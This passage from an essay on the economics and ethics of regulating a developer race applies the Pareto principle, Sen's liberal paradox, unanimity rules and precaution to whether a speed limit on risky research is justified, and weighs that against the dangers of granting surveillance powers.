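Enforcing a right too rigidly can also hurt everyone, as this bargain shows. A ban would leave all three parties with nothing, so a government that refused to let the public accept any risk in return for payment would make them all worse off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that every principle of fairness based on anything besides people's welfare must sometimes make everyone worse off. Chang replies that a theory with several principles can give the Pareto principle priority and apply fairness only when people's interests conflict. On that view, the government should allow the bargain if everyone affected wants it, but can still protect anyone who refuses.

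People may also want to act because nobody knows how large the danger is. The regulator described earlier didn't know which of two kinds of technology it faced, and a limit of 1/2 was worth imposing only if the chance of the more dangerous kind was at least 47 percent. A government that wants to avoid the worst result will impose the limit however small that chance is. If the chance is only 10 percent, the limit lowers expected total welfare by 0.158. Precaution makes more sense if the disaster would be irreversible, but a fair comparison also has to include the disasters that the technology might prevent.

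### Grounds for leaving an inefficient race alone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists have treated the Pareto criterion as their core ethical principle and thought they should concentrate on exposing inefficiency. But people who value liberty may reject an improvement that everybody would prefer. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even minimal respect for individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle.

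In Amartya Sen's example, either of two people could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the second enjoy it. The second would most like to see the prude forced to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides only about their own reading, the prude refuses and the second person reads the book, even though both would prefer that the prude read it.

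A race can have the same structure. Each developer decides about its own research, and both dislike the result. Someone who believes in a right to do research might therefore oppose a speed limit even if both developers would be better off under it. Farber, in *Autonomy, Welfare, and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the Pareto principle has no deep connection with freedom, because libertarians want people to get what they choose for themselves, while the principle favours what would best advance their welfare. Chang answers that people can give up their rights. If both developers sign a binding agreement to slow down, enforcing it respects their liberty as well as their welfare. But that argument wouldn't justify imposing the limit on a developer that refused to sign.

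The strength of a developer's claim to liberty depends on how its research affects others. Sen's critics Hillinger and Lapham argued that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice once it affects other people's welfare. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, Sen (1971) objected that people would then be free only as long as nobody minded, which would leave minorities and private life unprotected. This objection is persuasive when others merely disapprove of a choice, such as reading a book, but much less so when the choice might injure them, as a developer's might. The claim to liberty is therefore strongest in a race that only wastes the developers' own money, such as a patent race with duplicated research, and weakest in one that might end in a shared disaster.

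Others distrust any authority that claims to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who opposed state intervention, argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that claims about social welfare must satisfy a rule of unanimity. In an essay for Econlib, Anthony de Jasay describes as "question-begging" all attempts to work out the net effect of changes that have both winners and losers. But a rule of unanimity favours whatever is already happening. Once a race has begun, the developers can veto a limit, though before it begins the public could use the same rule to veto the race.

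A narrower argument against intervening is that the powers needed to stop the race could be worse than the race. A government that can inspect every large data centre could use the same access to watch its critics or help a favoured company. Unlike ordinary government failure, this risk remains even if the first regulator is competent and honest, because later governments would inherit the powers. In the example, ending the race gains the developers at most 0.056 between them, so even a modest risk of abuse might be reason enough not to intervene. Moving to the social optimum gains society as a whole 0.347, which would justify a larger risk.
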